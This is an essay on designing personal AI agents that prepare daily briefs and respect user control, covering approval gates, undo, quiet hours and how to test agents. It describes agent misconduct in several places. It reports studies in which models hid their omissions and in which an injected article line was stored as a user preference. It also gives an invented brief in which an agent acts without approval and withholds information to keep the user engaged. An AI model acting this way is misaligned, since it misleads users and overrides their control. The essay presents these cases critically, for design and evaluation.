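In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which condensed two decades of advice into 18 rules. Under these rules, a system should explain why it did something, be easy to dismiss or correct, do less when in doubt, and tell users when it changes. 49 design practitioners checked the rules against 20 popular products. This showed that the rules made sense for many kinds of software, but it didn't test whether people were better off with software that followed them.

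The control with the best evidence behind it is a short list of priorities that the user writes and only she can change. The lecturer's might read:

- The book comes first until noon.
- Students' deadlines come before administration.
- Keep one place in the brief for the cello.
- I would rather see three needless items than miss one deadline.

In Lucca's email test, one-line descriptions of the owner's projects made one model far more accurate. A written list of projects also breaks the feedback loop in which an agent learns from behaviour that its own briefs have shaped. OpenAI similarly concluded from Pulse that users should be able to steer proactive features.

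The agent should put its guesses about the user's preferences in a separate list, where she can accept or delete them. This would also expose preferences that came from somebody else. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) asked models to summarise a news article containing one visible line requesting that AI assistants give short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's preference every time, while Claude Haiku never did. Gemini's later answers then left out something critical in 93% of cases, compared with 21% after the same article without the line. A user who saw "prefers no warnings" among the guesses could delete it.

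### Reasons and omissions

Participants at the March workshop wanted agents to explain "why now", why they had chosen a suggestion, what data they had used and what the alternatives were (Kaur and colleagues). For a brief, half a line is enough, such as "needs a reply by noon (her email, Monday)". No one has directly tested such reasons in a daily brief, and a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the ranking. It is safer if ordinary program code does the ranking, as in AutoBuddy, and produces the reason from the same scores.

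The brief should also list what it left out. Models can't be relied on to do this unprompted, especially when the user appears to prefer short answers. *Remembered as Brief* found that when users had asked for brevity and an answer omitted something critical, the model failed to mention the omission in 78% to 96% of cases. Software can produce the list without relying on the model's judgement, by comparing the candidate messages with those included in the brief. The lecturer won't read 56 unselected messages every morning, but she can read one line naming the closest runners-up and open the full list when she suspects something is missing.

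### Quiet hours that hold

During quiet hours, the agent may interrupt only for reasons the user has listed, such as a change to one of today's meetings. At other times, it still weighs the value of each alert against the disruption it causes. The Indian notification experiment supports giving people their messages at fixed times.

The software that delivers the messages should enforce the quiet hours. *Why Bother Me Again?* found that models had trouble departing from their usual behavior even when given the user's correct preference. In that benchmark, a separate program carried out whichever setting the model chose, for instance by holding an action until the user approved it. The model could still choose the wrong setting, but the program applied its choice throughout the task. *Why Bother Me Again?* also notes that current agent software lacks enforceable controls for many such preferences.

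Using the same level of deference for everything would often be wrong. The benchmark's four simulated users, modelled on television characters, wanted different treatment at work and in private life in 18 of 56 comparisons. The lecturer might let her agent answer colleagues' scheduling questions by itself but require it to ask her before ever writing to her sister.

### Approval gates

An *approval gate* is a point where the agent must stop and get the user's consent before acting. Anthropic promises that Duet "waits for your ok when it matters". In its sample conversation, Duet asks before paying the $640 permit fee and before sending an investor an email. But after the payment, it asks the county for an inspection on one of two dates, with no sign that the owner approved them. The payment request also expires in eight minutes, probably for security, but the time limit makes it harder for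 the owner to decide carefully.

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's dots can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it. They can also watch and redirect a dot's work in an Activity View. Users must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password. In one demonstration, a dot notices that someone is working through dinner, suggests two meals with prices, and waits for approval before ordering. The approval step protects the user's money, but by then the dot has already raised the subject of dinner and chosen both options. Meta's Muse also asks before it buys anything.

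All three gates mainly cover actions such as spending and sending, and none covers how the agent ranks tasks. The agent can therefore comply with every gate and still fill the user's morning with the wrong tasks.

Asking users for more approvals doesn't necessarily give them more control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 Americans use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. The participants had given the researchers real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know. One group approved every message before the agent sent it, another could only watch, and a third approved only the messages a second model flagged as possibly sensitive.

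The third group felt more in control than the group that approved everything. They also had fewer privacy concerns, trusted the agent more and were better at spotting leaks. People who could only watch had about as much concern and trust as those who approved everything. The result suggests that people pay more attention to an approval request when they don't get one for every message. However, Zhang and colleagues tested a single session of about fifteen minutes, with an old model and privacy as the only risk. The result also depends on a detector that catches the right messages, and no comparable detector exists for mistakes in how an agent ranks a user's priorities for the morning.

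### When approval becomes a reflex

In the asking example, too many requests can make asking less valuable by leading the lecturer to approve more bad plans. Suppose she approves every good plan and approves bad ones at rate *r*. Asking is then worth 6 − 8r. If she gets five requests a day and approves 10% of the bad plans, each request is worth 5.2. If she gets forty and approves 80%, each is worth −0.4, and the agent would do better to drop the plan.

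Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent asked by default for approval before every file change and command, and that some developers responded by turning the checks off. Anthropic then introduced a mode in which an automatic check decides which actions to allow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this check matched or outperformed developers clicking through the prompts. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though outside testers contributed to it.

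Developers' own permission rules, except some very broad ones, still apply before the automatic check. A personal agent could likewise apply its user's rules first. But an automatic check can recognise a dangerous command with little information about the programmer, whereas only the lecturer knows whether Thursday at five matters to her.

Kaur and colleagues mention permission ladders, which let people give an agent more freedom in stages. On the bottom step, the agent may only mention something. On the second it may prepare a draft, on the third it may act in a way the user can undo, and on the top step it may act and report afterwards. The lecturer could move calendar replies up a step after a month without mistakes and leave condolence notes at the bottom.

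### Undo and review

An agent has less need to ask first when its user can easily reverse what it does. In the example of the cleared afternoon, suppose the lecturer can restore her meetings at a total loss of 3 instead of 20. Acting without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. Asking is worth about 4.3, assuming a 10% error rate and subtracting one point for the interruption, so the agent should act and tell her. This depends on her noticing bad changes in time. If she notices only half of them, acting is worth 1.4 and asking about 3.9, so the agent should ask. An undo button therefore needs a visible notice next to it, and it doesn't help much once six colleagues have made other plans.

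Even a good list goes out of date, as it did for the cyclist with the broken leg. Once a month, the agent could show the lecturer her priorities next to a record of how she spent her time and ask which still apply. It should mark inactive goals but not delete them, or the cello would disappear again. Goals with a natural end, such as the ban on committee work, can have an end date. The review would take only five minutes a month, although nobody has tested how often people need one.

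### A pushy brief and a deferential one

This invented brief covers the lecturer's morning in a way that an agent trained on clicks and completed tasks might write it:

> Good morning! FIVE things need you today and the clock is ticking.
>
> 1. Only 21 days left for your chapter. Publishers cancel late books!
> 2. Your student is desperate for that reference. It's written, just tap to send.
> 3. I fixed your meeting clash by moving one to Thursday at five.
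> 4. The journal editor wrote back. You'll want to see this.
> 5. Your travel claim STILL has no receipt.
>
> You cleared 92% of your list last week. Can you reach 100%? Also, I noticed something odd in your contract. Want to hear it?

The same agent could instead write:

> **Tuesday**
>
> Your list puts the book first until noon, but item 1 is due by then.
>
> 1. A student needs a reference by noon (her email, Monday). I've drafted one but couldn't open her transcript, so the draft doesn't mention her grades.
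> 2. Your chapter is due in three weeks (contract). You planned two hours for it this morning.
> 3. Two of tomorrow's meetings clash. The only other time that suits everyone is Thursday at five, which you keep for the cello. I haven't moved anything.
> 4. The journal editor wants small changes by the end of next month.
> 5. Your contract gives no date for the second half of your advance. You may want to ask the publisher.
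>
> I left out your travel claim (you do these on Fridays), your library books and 56 other messages. [See all]

The second version is longer, but she can decide what to do about nearly every item without opening anything else. The first hides the missing transcript and takes up her cello hour. Its score encourages her to value a cleared list for its own sake, and its last line withholds information to keep her reading. The second still steers her by putting the student first, and she will probably write the reference before the chapter, but it gives the reason for that order and she can change the rule behind it.

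### How to test an agent

One test is to have users write down their priorities for the day before they see the brief. Suppose the lecturer ranks five things in the order reference, chapter, cello, clashing meetings, travel claim. Her agent puts the reference first, then the meetings, the claim and the chapter, and omits the cello, which counts as last. The two rankings agree on six of the ten pairs and disagree on four, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2. Her own rankings would also vary if she wrote them twice. If two of her lists for the same day typically have a tau of 0.7, an agent can't be expected to score much higher.

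A test that only checks whether the agent's priorities match those the user held beforehand would penalise an agent that rightly told her something new, so testers also need to ask about regret. A week after a day with the agent, she marks what she wishes she had skipped that day and what she wishes she had done. She needs a record of the day that includes what she left undone and doesn't come from the agent. People regret some of their choices even without an agent, so testers compare her answers with those for days when she didn't use it.

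The override rate, or how often a user changes or rejects the agent's proposals, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A fall from 20% to 2% could mean that the agent has learned her preferences or that she has stopped reading. With her consent, testers could plant an occasional bad proposal, such as a meeting during the hour she keeps for cello, and block the agent from carrying it out. Catching nine out of ten would be evidence that she is reviewing the proposals she approves, but if she catches only two, the low override rate may reflect inattention.

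Testers should also count how often the agent overrides its user. *PairPref* (2026) has a useful design that keeps a user's preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the model should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. It also distinguishes between disclosed and silent departures from the preference. AlShikh's silent changes would fail such a test even where there were good reasons for them.

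The slowest test is to switch the agent off. Researchers could follow people for a month before they get an agent, then switch it off for a randomly chosen half of them after six months of use. They would compare missed deadlines, time spent on each person's own priorities, and how easily people could state those priorities. If the group without the agent returns to its results from the month before people got it, the agent helped while they used it but had no lasting effect. If the group does worse than in that month, people have probably lost a skill, and if it does better, they may have learned something from the agent. Researchers should analyze the first week after the switch-off separately, because people will still be relearning where to look for things.
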